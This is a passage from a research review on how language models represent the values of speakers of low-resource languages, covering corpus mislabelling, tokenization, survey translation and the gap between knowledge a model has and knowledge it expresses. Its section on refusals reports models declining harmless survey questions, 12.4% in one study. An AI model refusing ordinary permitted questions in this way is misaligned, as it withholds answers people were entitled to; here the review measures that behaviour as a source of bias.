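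Mislabelled text probably undermines cultural representation less directly than *AfroScope* (2026), a study of African language data, argues. In ordinary pretraining, a model is trained on the text but not the label, so an English page filed under Hausa doesn't teach it that the page's views are Nigerian. But such pages make the amount of Hausa text look larger than it is. Developers who repeat text from small languages to balance their training data may also repeat the wrong text. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb2, sensibly concludes that people who know the language have to define the checks.

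### Bibles, encyclopedias and campaigns

In FineWeb2, 1,320 of the 1,868 combinations of language and script (about 70%) get more than half their documents from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mainly Bible sites. That share counts each combination equally, however many people use it, and over 600 of these corpora have 100 documents or fewer. We therefore can't infer much from it about Swahili or Amharic. HPLT 3.0 covers fewer and generally larger languages, but Bible sites still supply more than half the documents in up to 25 of its almost 200 datasets, especially those for African languages.

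Scripture is an odd source for the values of people alive today. Its authors lived in the ancient Near East, and the content is much the same in every language. Where people are very religious, it might push a model towards the right answer about the importance of God, but the model can't learn from it how much they trust their courts. The scripture can also come from the wrong religion. Most Hausa speakers are Muslim, so Christian pages in Hausa represent a minority. The sites that Penedo and colleagues count as Bible-related include that of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who generally don't vote, so their views on politics are a poor guide to other people's.

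Wikipedia has a different weakness because its editors try to keep opinions out. Small editions may also contain a lot of text in the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues found so much English in some that many of the "most common words" they extracted were English. Anyone can also fill a small edition with machine translations, and there may be few fluent editors to notice. These articles use local words, but foreign authors chose the topics, the examples and what to leave out.

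The same is true of machine-translated pages elsewhere. Readers of the Yoruba sample in HPLT 3.0 judged only 0–5% of documents unnatural, a category that includes obvious machine translation. But good translations can pass unnoticed, and the judgement is subjective. One reader of Czech called 34% of the texts unnatural and another 1%. Oepen and colleagues are also machine-translating high-quality English documents to create more training text for underrepresented languages. The translations may well teach a model grammar and facts, but the opinions in them will be those of people who write in English.

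Governments and aid organisations also publish in small languages, often to tell people what they should do. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is so widely translated that researchers use it to test language detectors in over 400 languages. It states the United Nations' values, which speakers of a given language may not share. Campaign leaflets can be even more misleading. A charity prints leaflets against child marriage where many families practise it, so a model that took the leaflets as typical local opinion would mistake local acceptance of the practice for opposition.

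Larger languages have more ordinary writing. Oepen and colleagues sorted text in 104 languages by type. The most common type was usually narrative, especially news, though in the larger European languages, descriptions meant to sell something were at least as common. News is much closer to current life than scripture is, but the journalists who write it are mostly educated people in cities.

### Why more text may not mean truer values

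Web text represents people in proportion to how much they write, so it leaves out those who write nothing. A survey team, by contrast, tries to give every adult the same chance of being interviewed. In poor countries, the people who write online are likely to be younger, richer, better educated and more often male than the population as a whole.

Suppose that one adult in five writes online, and that 60% of these writers find divorce acceptable, compared with 20% of other adults. Then 28% of all adults find divorce acceptable, but an estimate based on the writers' text would be 60%. Ten times as much text from the same people would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 28%.

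AlKhamissi and colleagues' weaker results for less educated people fit this argument. But the argument is too strong if it assumes that a model can learn only the opinions of the people who write, because writers also describe other people. A newspaper article on why villagers disapprove of divorce is evidence about the villagers, even if its author disagrees with them, and one survey report could be more informative than thousands of posts. So more text can help even when its authors are unrepresentative, if they write about people unlike themselves.

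Censorship is harder to get around, because it affects both what people say about themselves and what journalists can report about them. Where the state deletes criticism or punishes its authors, more text may only repeat what is allowed. China is the obvious test because Chinese has the second-largest corpus in FineWeb2, after Russian. Kazemi and colleagues' high error for Mandarin is consistent with this, but Liu and colleagues found GPT-5 almost as accurate for China as for Germany once the prompt named the country. So censorship doesn't prevent a good match on the questions the survey asked in China. However, the survey left out some of the most sensitive questions there, and people may be guarded about those with interviewers too.

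### Speech and newly collected text

Many people who never write online speak on the radio, in meetings or to interviewers, so recordings could include some of the people missing from the web. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) presents speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages, about ten times as many as Common Crawl's language detector can identify. Its developers used existing recordings and paid for new ones, but the labelling problem remained. When they had speakers check small samples in 206 languages, 20 of those languages had recordings with the wrong language code.

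*WorldSpeech* (2026) instead gathers recordings and transcripts from sources such as parliaments and broadcasters. Its labels are more reliable, with 98.5% of hours in the stated language, although 18% of the hours labelled as Afrikaans from the South African parliament were in English. But legislators are hardly a cross-section of society, so a radio phone-in would be more useful than a parliamentary debate for learning what ordinary people think, even if the debate is easier to obtain with an accurate transcript.

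Volunteers are also finding written text that crawlers miss. By Common Crawl's count, 67 people had made 266 contributions to its Web Languages Project, adding over 4,700 non-English addresses to the list it crawls from. This is tiny next to 2.14 billion pages, but one address can lead to a whole site, and a single newspaper archive could make a large difference for a language with a few thousand pages. The test lines that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues collected total about 80 million characters, far too few to train a large model. The lines are mainly useful for improving the detectors, which could then recover more of what people have already written.

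## What does tokenization do to languages with little text?

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens. Developers build tokenizers mostly from text in widely used languages, so they usually cut words in smaller languages into more pieces. This makes models more expensive to use in those languages and reduces how much text they can process at once. It probably also makes the languages somewhat harder for models to learn. However, none of the studies cited here tests whether the extra splitting makes a model harder to steer towards a society's values.

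### Building a vocabulary

Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by joining pieces that often appear side by side. Suppose a tiny collection of text contains the English words "water" 50 times and "her" 20 times, and "ruwa", the Hausa word for water, three times. The vocabulary starts with the seven letters in these words. The program then finds the most common pair of neighbouring pieces, adds it as a new token, and repeats:

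| Step | Most common pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + r | 70 | er |
| 2 | w + a | 53 | wa |
| 3 | wa + t (tied with t + er) | 50 | wat |
| 4 | wat + er | 50 | water |
| 5 | h + er | 20 | her |

If the developer stops here, with 12 tokens, each English word is a single token, but "ruwa" takes three tokens, "r", "u" and "wa". "wa" is a token only because "water" is so common. Two more steps would make "ruwa" a single token, but in a real collection, tens of thousands of more frequent pieces would come first.

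Real tokenizers usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of letters. There are only 256 possible bytes, so a small starting vocabulary can represent any text. But an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte while an Amharic or Hindi letter takes three, so a rare script can end up with several tokens per letter. For example, *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4's tokenizer used nine tokens for a word meaning "you" in Shan, a language of Myanmar, and one for the English word.

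### How many more tokens?

Researchers use two main measures. Tokens per word, also called fertility, is the number of tokens in a text divided by its number of words. The token ratio is the number of tokens a text takes in one language divided by the number the same text takes in another, usually English.

The token ratio is the better guide to cost, because languages differ in how much they pack into a word. Zulu often uses one long word where English uses several short ones, so its words take many tokens but a Zulu text has fewer of them. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, compares tokens per word but treats the result as the extra cost of expressing the same meaning, which is right only if both languages use the same number of words. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, instead counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. These are their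 results for GPT-4o's tokenizer, with English as 1:

| | Tokens per word (Somide) | Tokens for the same text (Câmara) |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.35 | 2.15 |
| Swahili | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 3.14 |
| Zulu | 2.26 | 1.62 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 6.76 |

Hausa uses far fewer tokens per word than Zulu but more tokens for the same text. The choice of text could explain some of the difference, since the Declaration is a legal document and Somide used general sentences. Câmara cites another audit that put Yoruba at 2.37.

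The differences between languages used to be larger. Petrov and colleagues compared 17 tokenizers on the same 2,000 sentences in 200 languages. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the number of tokens ranged from about 1.5 times the English count for Portuguese to 15 times for Shan.

OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024 and kept it for GPT-5. In its announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), a short Hindi greeting falls from 90 tokens to 31 and the English version from 27 to 24, which lowers the ratio of Hindi to English tokens from 3.3 to 1.3. The announcement gives examples in 20 languages, none of them native to sub-Saharan Africa.

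Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, measured the languages of India on full sentences and found much less even progress. The last column is for a model from Sarvam, an Indian company:

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
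| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

Text in Santali, which has its own script, takes slightly more tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer than it did before. Mizo uses Latin letters, so it never took very many tokens, and the new tokenizer barely reduced the number.

### What the extra tokens cost

AI companies usually charge by the token. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer-service chatbot handling 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost about 57,000 rupees in English and 284,000 in Odia. The choice of model affects the cost even more than the language does, as the Odia chatbot would cost about 5,100 rupees on Sarvam's larger model. Replies also take longer in languages that need more tokens, because models write one token at a time.

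A model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, and this limit is called its context window. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT summarise news articles when its window was 4,096 tokens. Most of the Telugu and Amharic prompts had no room for even one worked example, though such examples improved the results in most languages where they fit.

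This is a much smaller problem today. By Somide's count, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 words of English. At Câmara's ratio, the same window holds Amharic text equivalent to about 15,500 English words. That is more than enough for a country's name, a persona or a few survey answers. The limit matters only if someone wants to give the model a large collection of local newspapers or interviews.

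### Do more tokens mean worse answers?

When a word is a single token, a model can learn directly what tends to appear around it. If a word such as "ruwa" is split into three tokens, the model has to learn its meaning from the combination of "r", "u" and "wa", each of which also appears in many unrelated words. Models learn many rare English words this way, but it presumably takes more examples, and languages with little text have few.

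In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared ten models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages with the number of tokens per word. The questions covered five subjects, such as geography and economics. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, accuracy fell as tokens per word rose. The link was statistically significant in 24 combinations, and in 12 after correcting for the number of tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

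Somide found no link between tokens per word and accuracy for GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.04 across 15 African languages. Wolof and Swahili had almost the same number of tokens per word, but accuracy was 37% in Wolof and 74% in Swahili. Somide concludes that the amount of training text, not tokenization, determines accuracy.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because both are consistent with a moderate link for GPT-4o. Somide's correlation is based on only 15 languages, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5. Lundin and colleagues found correlations between −0.29 and −0.50 for the same model.

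Neither study controls for the amount of training text, as Lundin and colleagues acknowledge. Languages with little text tend to have both more tokens per word and weaker results, so a lack of text could explain the whole pattern. A model can also improve a lot without a better tokenizer. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models use the same tokenizer, but in Lundin and colleagues' tests R1, which reasons at length before answering, averaged 67% in the African languages, compared with 54% for V3.

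Two other studies control for the amount of text. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) examined small models that each learned a single language. Models usually do worse in languages like Turkish, which build long words from many parts, than in languages like English. But the number of tokens needed for the same text didn't predict how well the models did. The gap between the two kinds of language was also no longer statistically significant among models whose training data was adjusted for some languages needing more bytes to express the same content.

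This suggests that the amount of text matters more than the number of tokens. But each of these models had its own tokenizer, so no language had to compete with English for space in the vocabulary, as small languages do in commercial models.

Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, tested shared vocabularies by training small models on the same text in 31 languages with 54 different tokenizers, then measuring how well each model predicted new text. The choice of tokenizer affected every language, and generally affected those with less training text more (a correlation of −0.52). Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training text made predictions worse in all 31 languages.

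This is the best evidence here that tokenization has an effect of its own. But even Tamil and Bengali, which had the least text of the 31 languages, have far more than Hausa. The study also mainly measured how well models predict text, which is quite different from how accurately they describe people's views on divorce or the courts.

### Repairing the tokenizer

A larger vocabulary can hold tokens for more languages. Meta increased the vocabulary from 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 to about 200,000 in Llama 4. By Somide's count, Amharic needs 9.68 times as many tokens per word as English in Llama 3.1, 3.05 times as many in Llama 4, and 2.47 times as many in Google's Gemma 4, which has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens.

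But a larger vocabulary helps only the languages that developers make room for. Aya Expanse, a model designed to be multilingual, has a vocabulary of 255,000 tokens but does worse on African languages than Qwen 3, which has 152,000. Sarvam's first model, with a vocabulary of just 68,000, needs only 1.14 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, but 7.41 times as many for Urdu. A tokenizer may also help languages its developers weren't thinking of. Câmara, whose company develops language models, found that the ratios of Guarani and Quechua tokens to English tokens were about 24% lower with a tokenizer built for Portuguese than with the best global tokenizer, perhaps because Guarani and Quechua spelling has Spanish and Portuguese roots. But the Portuguese tokenizer needs over 50% more tokens for English than for the same text in Portuguese, so the lower ratios don't show that Guarani and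 Quechua need fewer tokens in absolute terms.

When Meister and colleagues gave small languages a larger share of the text used to build the tokenizer, the models got worse at predicting text in the languages this was supposed to help. In one test, Tamil received the largest share and its predictions worsened the most. The researchers suspect that the models saw too little Tamil to learn what all the additional tokens meant. The damage to Tamil was about half as large when the models had enough text to train without repeating any, but developers often have to repeat text in small languages.

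The more modest change of building the tokenizer from all 31 languages, instead of the six largest, worked much better. It improved predictions in 30 of the 31, with no measurable loss in English. Developers should therefore include languages with little text, but shouldn't assume that giving those languages extra space will help.

Giving languages equal shares of a tokenizer's training text doesn't equalize their token counts. Ahia and colleagues built tokenizers from the same content in different languages, and some scripts needed more tokens than others. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) also reports little benefit from using the same content in every language, but a substantial benefit from letting tokens span the spaces between words.

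Developers can also add tokens to a finished model. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) did this for 12 languages by joining the pieces of split letters into single tokens. In a small Llama model, the internal state at the end of the text was often similar with the old and new tokens. This suggests that the added tokens can lower the cost of processing text but leave the model's understanding of it about the same.

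Byte-level models read text one byte at a time, so they don't need a chosen vocabulary. They still treat languages unequally because some scripts need more bytes than others. Petrov and colleagues found that the same text took over four times as many bytes in Burmese or Tibetan as in Chinese. They measured only length, so their result doesn't show whether byte-level models give better or worse answers in these languages.

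### Tokens and values

Tokenization can distort measurements of a model's values when researchers compare the probabilities of possible answers, such as "important" and "unimportant" in the early fill-in-the-blank tests. The comparison is easy if each answer is a single token, but if the answers take several tokens, researchers who look only at the first one may not be able to tell them apart.

Comparing answers by the probability of their first token could fail completely in Amharic. All the ordinary Amharic letters start with the same byte, so if a tokenizer split them into single bytes, every answer in Amharic would have the same first token, and its probability wouldn't show which answer the model favoured. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in each answer avoids this problem, but it tends to penalise answers with more tokens, and which answers have more tokens depends on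 the language and the tokenizer.

Jian and colleagues scored a single option letter, which avoids most of these problems if each letter is one token in every language. The studies cited here don't measure how much first-token scoring has distorted results about values.

Evidence that tokenization affects values is only indirect. The closest comparison is Kazemi and colleagues' test of GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, which found that GPT-4o's errors depended less on the amount of web text. GPT-4o had a better tokenizer, but it was also a newly trained model, so either change could explain the difference. They also found larger errors for Hausa and Amharic than for Swahili. Swahili needs fewer tokens than either language, but it also has more text.

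Arabic doesn't fit the theory that tokenization is the main problem. With Qwen2.5's tokenizer, Câmara's ratio is 1.39 for Arabic and 1.65 for German. Yet Egypt, Jordan and Iraq were among the countries with the lowest accuracy in Jian and colleagues' test, which included three Qwen2.5 models.

That test and most other tests of country cues were in English, so the models' difficulties can't have come from how the tokenizer split the prompts. Poor tokenization could still have made it harder for models to learn about Ethiopians from Amharic text during training, but a better tokenizer wouldn't increase the small amount of Amharic text available.

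## How much does translation distort the test and the remedy?

Translation can distort the survey questions people answered, the prompts models receive and the text developers train models on. A different translation between English and another well-documented language usually preserves the broad pattern of a model's answers but can noticeably change individual scores. Nobody seems to have measured how the choice of translation affects the values models express in low-resource languages, where machine translation ranges from good (Hausa) to nearly useless (Fongbe, a language of Benin).

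### The questions people answered

The World Values Survey provides its questionnaire in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish. National teams translate it into other languages, and the organisers check every version before interviews begin. Some odd wordings still get through. Kazemi and colleagues asked native speakers to compare the English questionnaire with their own language's version, and they found several:

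- The English version asks whether children suffer when a mother works for pay. The Vietnamese version asks whether they suffer when she spends too much time working.
- The Hausa version has "ta'addanci", which means terrorism, where the English has crime.
- The Swahili version uses "imani", which doesn't fully imply religion.
- The Chinese version of a question about whether a man may beat his wife leaves out "for a man".

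These notes can be wrong. For example, the Russian reader objected that the term for "housewife" means something like an owner who is at home, but it is a standard Russian term for a housewife.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* gives another example. The English survey refers to "having casual sex", the German version to sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version to sex outside marriage. An unmarried couple who have lived together for ten years would fall under the Arabic question but not the German one.

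Even with a bad translation, comparing people with a model is fair if both answer the same wording. Both studies therefore sensibly kept the flawed questions. But if Egyptians answered the Arabic question and the model gets the English one, any difference caused by the wording counts as the model's error. This usually makes a country cue in English look less effective than it is. It can also make the language cue look more effective than it is, because switching the prompt to Arabic gives the model the question that Egyptians answered. The bias reverses if a faulty wording happens to bring people's answers closer to the model's default.

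### How survey researchers test equivalence

The preferred way to prevent such problems is team translation. As the European Values Study's *The TRAPD method for survey translation* explains, at least two translators work independently, then meet with a reviewer to compare their drafts. An adjudicator approves the result for a trial with respondents. Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016), in *Translation*, recommend this over back-translation, in which someone translates the text back into English and compares it with the original. A word-for-word translation can easily pass that check even if it sounds strange to respondents.

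Translators need to take as much care with the answer options as with the questions. Mohler and colleagues describe surveys in China, Germany, Sweden and the United States in which inconsistent translations of "fair" on a health rating scale changed the distribution of answers. When several questions share a scale, a translation error in it affects all of them.

After the interviews, researchers can test for measurement invariance, which means that questions measure the same attitude in the same way in every group. They take several questions about one attitude, such as support for gender equality, and model each answer as:

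answer = a + b × attitude + noise

Here, b is how strongly the question reflects the attitude, and a is the expected answer from someone whose attitude is at zero. Comparing two countries' averages requires a and b to be the same in both. If Vietnamese respondents agree with the question about working mothers more than their other answers on gender would predict, then a for that question is higher in Vietnam. The test can't show whether the translation caused this or whether Vietnamese people see working mothers differently from other gender issues.

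Widely used measures often fail this test. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' values, cites Sokolov's analysis of the emancipative values index, which is built from WVS questions. Sokolov found that only the part about personal choice, on issues such as abortion, was equivalent across countries. Welzel, who created the index, considers strict invariance too demanding, while Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring it distorts the conclusions. The dispute is mainly about scores that combine several questions, but comparing one question at a time doesn't solve the problem, because researchers then have nothing to check that question against.

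Models may also respond differently from people, even when a question is translated well. *GYROval* reports that people who agree with statements on one side of an issue tend to disagree with statements on the other (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82), whereas in language models, agreement with the two sides rose together (0.61 to 0.81). A model that tends to agree with everything could look closer to a population or further from it, depending on which way the question is worded.

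### The questions models receive

Researchers who test models in several languages can use the official survey wording, a machine translation, or a machine translation corrected by native speakers. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reviewed 16 earlier multilingual studies. Seven used machine translation with only automatic checks or a manual check of a sample. Only one had native speakers correct the translations, and it covered just English and Arabic.

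Official wording is best for comparing a model with survey respondents, but it isn't always available. Shankar and colleagues, for example, needed new translations of the Pew questions. When several translators worked on the same questions, they agreed closely (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). But even careful translators may choose different words from those Sri Lankans heard in the original interviews.

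Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) ran the most direct experiment on how much this matters, in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They gave five models the Political Compass, a set of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic and a social axis, each from −10 to 10. They compared the official Spanish and French versions with new translations by DeepL, a machine translation service. DeepL worded 55 of the 62 Spanish statements differently, but the models' answers to the two versions correlated at about 0.95.

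The table gives some of the shifts in the models' positions when the researchers switched from English to another language:

| Model, language and axis | Official translation | DeepL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, French, economic | −1.72 | −1.63 |
| GPT-4o, French, social | −2.41 | −2.00 |
| GPT-4o, French, economic | −0.94 | −1.92 |
| Mistral Large, Spanish, economic | −1.72 | −1.19 |
| Qwen-2.5, French, economic | 0.31 | −0.47 |

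Across all 20 comparisons with English, the shifts averaged about 1.4 points, and changing the translation altered them by an average of about 0.4. Some of that 0.4 is random variation between sessions. So the large shifts are mostly real, but a study that finds a small shift could easily have found none, or one in the opposite direction, with another translator. The experiment didn't compare the models with people, so it can't show which translation would have made the models look better aligned.

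Two more studies suggest that translation errors explain only a small part of the differences between languages. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) tested moral judgements in English and Chinese. It estimates the bias from translation at less than 0.025 standard deviations, compared with language effects of over 1.6 standard deviations. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), a study of personal advice, repeated its analysis after dropping the 44% of prompts whose back-translations differed most from the English. Thirteen differences changed direction, but 12 of these had been close to zero.

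A fluent machine translation can also hide a weakness. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) gave 25 models the same test questions in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model:

| Test | English | Human translation | Model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| Logical relation between sentences (XNLI) | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

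The model's translation removed over half of the gap with English in both tests, probably because it stays close to the English original. A machine-translated test can therefore overstate how well models handle text written by a language's speakers. In a test of values, prompts that resemble English might also draw out more of what the model learned from English, and so make the language cue look weaker than it is. This last point is a guess, as the study didn't test values.

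*The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 864 questions from the WVS and the Arab Opinion Index, covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered accuracy by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Translation could explain part of this drop, because Claude translated the prompts and bilingual speakers checked them, so the wording may have differed from what survey respondents answered. The models' weaker command of these languages could also explain part of it.

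Another of their results is harder to explain by wording. When asked in Arabic, the models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English. The question was the same for each country except for the country's name, and changing the name changed the answer less often in Arabic.

### How good is machine translation?

Researchers usually grade translations automatically. BLEU counts how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human reference translation. chrF++ mostly compares sequences of characters, which is fairer to languages whose words take many forms. COMET is a model trained on human ratings to predict how people would rate a translation. Those ratings are mostly for European languages, according to *AfriScience-MT* (2026), which instead used a version adapted to African languages.

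Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, checked these scores against the judgement of three speakers of each language. The speakers rated 50 translated sentences from 1 to 5:

| Model | Hausa | Fongbe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.46 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.19 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.37 | 2.20 |

Fongbe has 2.3 million speakers, far fewer than Hausa. Both are low-resource languages, but a machine-translated questionnaire might be usable in Hausa after correction, while in Fongbe it would mostly test whether the model can guess what the question was. Today's models are stronger than the three tested, so the scores may be out of date, but Fongbe translation still needs to improve a lot.

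The automatic scores were misleading in both languages. In Hausa, Claude scored highest, but speakers preferred GPT-4o mini. In Fongbe, COMET gave its highest score to a small Qwen model that came last on BLEU and chrF++, so a researcher who relied on COMET alone could have chosen the worst translator. The reference translations were also unreliable, and one supposedly Fongbe sentence was in Chinese.

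*Omnilingual MT* (Costa-jussà, 2026), which presents a translation system for over 1,600 languages, reports that ordinary models can interpret many poorly supported languages but often fail to write them faithfully. A model may therefore understand a question typed by a Fongbe speaker even if it couldn't have translated that question into Fongbe. Tests that use badly machine-translated prompts would then understate how well the language cue works for real users.

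Moral content can survive imperfect translation. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) translated about 50,000 English social media posts into Polish, and programs that detect moral themes did almost as well on the Polish versions. Slang and culturally loaded expressions survived less well. But Polish is a well-supported language, so this result is weak evidence about Fongbe.

Some studies also translate the model's answers back into English before scoring them. Samway and colleagues found that this slightly changed the scores for Zulu, possibly because the translation lost some information, but hardly affected those for better-documented languages.

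### Refusals and unusable answers

Most studies leave out questions that a model refuses to answer or answers in an unusable form. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the models on average gave valid answers to 96.6% of questions when the prompt named a nationality in English, and 95.0% when it did so in the local language. GPT-4's rate fell much more, from 96% to 82%. The questions with the fewest valid answers were about pride in one's country and whether abortion is justifiable.

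Suppose a model's answers have an average gap of 0.25 on 80 ordinary questions and 0.50 on 20 questions about sex and religion, which makes the overall gap 0.30. If the model refuses those 20 questions in Arabic, the gap falls to 0.25, and Arabic looks like an effective cue even though none of the answers improved. Refusals can also hide an improvement. Naming a country helps most with questions about religion, so a model that refuses these will seem less steerable than it is.

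In the tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, Gemini gave usable answers to 86% of questions when playing a role, seven percentage points more than when making a prediction, so the two results aren't based on exactly the same questions. The distortion was probably small, because the starting gap would be identical for every country cue if the questions were the same, and it varied only between 0.362 and 0.368. This check can't detect the effect of questions that Gemini refused under every cue.

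Zahraei and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of harmless ones. The models refused less often in the local language than in English when asked to play a person from the country, but more often when asked to predict an average person's answer. Comparing these two prompts could therefore give different results in Arabic and English just because the models refused different questions.

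Not every number in a reply should be counted as an answer. Eriksson and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes declined to estimate a particular society's view and gave a general estimate instead. Counting that estimate would treat the model's default as its answer for the society and make the cue look weaker. They excluded such replies, which were rare.

Survey respondents skip questions too. In a European survey used by *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), 14.9% of respondents didn't place themselves on a left-right scale, and 13.2% didn't say how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. For each of these questions, at least one model also refused completely. If people with unpopular opinions are more likely to stay silent, the human average is also biased, and a model could be marked wrong for estimating the population's views correctly.

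### Translated training text

To fine-tune models in smaller languages, developers often machine-translate English examples of requests and good answers. They may also translate competing answers and reuse the original annotators' choices between them. Suppose someone asks what to do when their parents disapprove of the person they want to marry. An American annotator might prefer an answer that says to follow their heart over one that suggests asking an uncle to mediate. If developers translate both answers into Hausa and keep that choice, they train the model to treat the American's preferred advice as better for Hausa speakers too.

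Training a model on preferences in English can change its answers in other languages, even when no data is translated. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe a study by Weeber and colleagues (2026) in which training on political preferences in English alone shifted models' answers almost equally in five Western European languages. Avoiding translated data is therefore not enough to keep English-speaking annotators' values out of a model.

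For small languages, avoiding translated data often leaves developers with very little data. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) translated English instruction sets with Google Translate, had native speakers rate the quality, and added native and bilingual texts. This is a reasonable compromise, but the ratings covered only meaning and language, so a fluent translation of foreign advice would have passed. *LuxInstruct* (2025) avoids translating the answers by pairing text originally written in Luxembourgish with instructions in other languages. Its developers judge it better than machine-translated data, but they assessed its quality, not whose values it expresses.

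*CARE* (2025) comes closest to a direct test. It trained models on people's preferences between answers about different cultures, keeping the number of examples equal. Training only on examples about foreign cultures made the models worse on the native one. Adding native examples raised the score from 4.69 to 4.87 out of 10 for Chinese culture and from 2.98 to 3.50 for Arab culture. These are modest gains in cultural awareness, which isn't the same as matching survey answers. *CARE* also compared foreign with native subject matter, not translated with locally written versions of the same material.

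Translation can also supply text for pretraining. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) offers translated text in 36 languages and, based on tests in Norwegian, recommends combining it with native text to preserve idioms and cultural content. Its developers haven't verified that the translated text helps the languages with the least text.

Translated training data can make a remedy look better than it is, particularly if the test is also a translation from English. The model may then learn to handle English ideas in Hausa words, which would raise its score without bringing its answers closer to those of people in Kano.

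## Is local knowledge missing from the model, or present but not expressed?

A model can answer wrongly about a society because it never learned the relevant facts, or because it learned them but doesn't use them in its answer. Missing knowledge has to come from new text, while a better prompt might be enough to bring out unexpressed knowledge. Models often know common local facts that they don't express unprompted, such as typical names and dishes. But most of the models tested on Igbo customs seem not to have learned them at all. Researchers have done little to test whether knowledge of local values is missing or just unexpressed.

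If a model has local knowledge but doesn't express it, the right cue should bring it out, or a change to the model's internal state while it writes. No cue can bring out knowledge that is missing. Jian and colleagues' Jordanian example, where Arabic produced an answer that English hadn't, fits the explanation that the knowledge is present but not expressed. One cue that reliably works shows that the knowledge is there, but repeated failures don't show that it is missing, because another cue might still succeed.

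A simple test is to ask the same question in English and in the local language. Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, interpret the possible results roughly as follows:

| English answer | Local-language answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The model handles the local language badly |
| Wrong | Right | The model has the knowledge, but English doesn't bring it out |
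| Wrong | Wrong | The knowledge is missing |

Researchers tested 17 models with questions about eight Southeast Asian countries. One question is whether someone who bought a Golden Pillow, a variety of durian, from a Thai fruit stall bought bedding. The researchers attribute most errors to missing knowledge, partly because models adapted to the region did better. But prompts that drew attention to culture also helped, which suggests that the models already had some of the knowledge, unless the prompts supplied it.

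### The Igbo test

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a low-resource language in much more depth. About 30 million people speak Igbo, mostly in southern Nigeria. The researchers used community sources to write 296 questions about family, festivals and religion, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette. One question is how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five pieces.

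Eight models answered each question in English, in Igbo and in a mixture of the two. They were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, two GPT-OSS models, three Llama models and AfriqueQwen, which is trained for African languages. Each question had a multiple-choice version and an open version that asked for an explanation of two to four sentences. A native-speaking linguist gave the explanations for 59 questions separate scores from 0 to 2 for cultural accuracy, richness, quality of language and fit to the situation.

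For six models, cultural accuracy was extremely low with both English and mixed prompts and didn't differ significantly between them. GPT-4o mini, AfriqueQwen and the largest Llama and GPT-OSS models averaged 0.06 to 0.10 out of 2 across all prompts. Switching to Igbo mainly made the writing worse, and the two smallest Llama models almost stopped producing coherent answers. A model's poor Igbo can't explain why it fails in English, so these results point to missing knowledge.

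Gemini's accuracy instead rose from 0.24 in English to 0.58 with the mixed prompt and 0.78 in Igbo. The model learned nothing new between prompts, so it must have had knowledge that the English questions didn't bring out. Translation may be part of the reason. One English question words a proverb about where a child hangs a bag as "the height that a child's hand gets to". Someone who knew the Igbo proverb might not recognise it in this form. Gemini still had large gaps, as only 26% of its explanations were fully correct.

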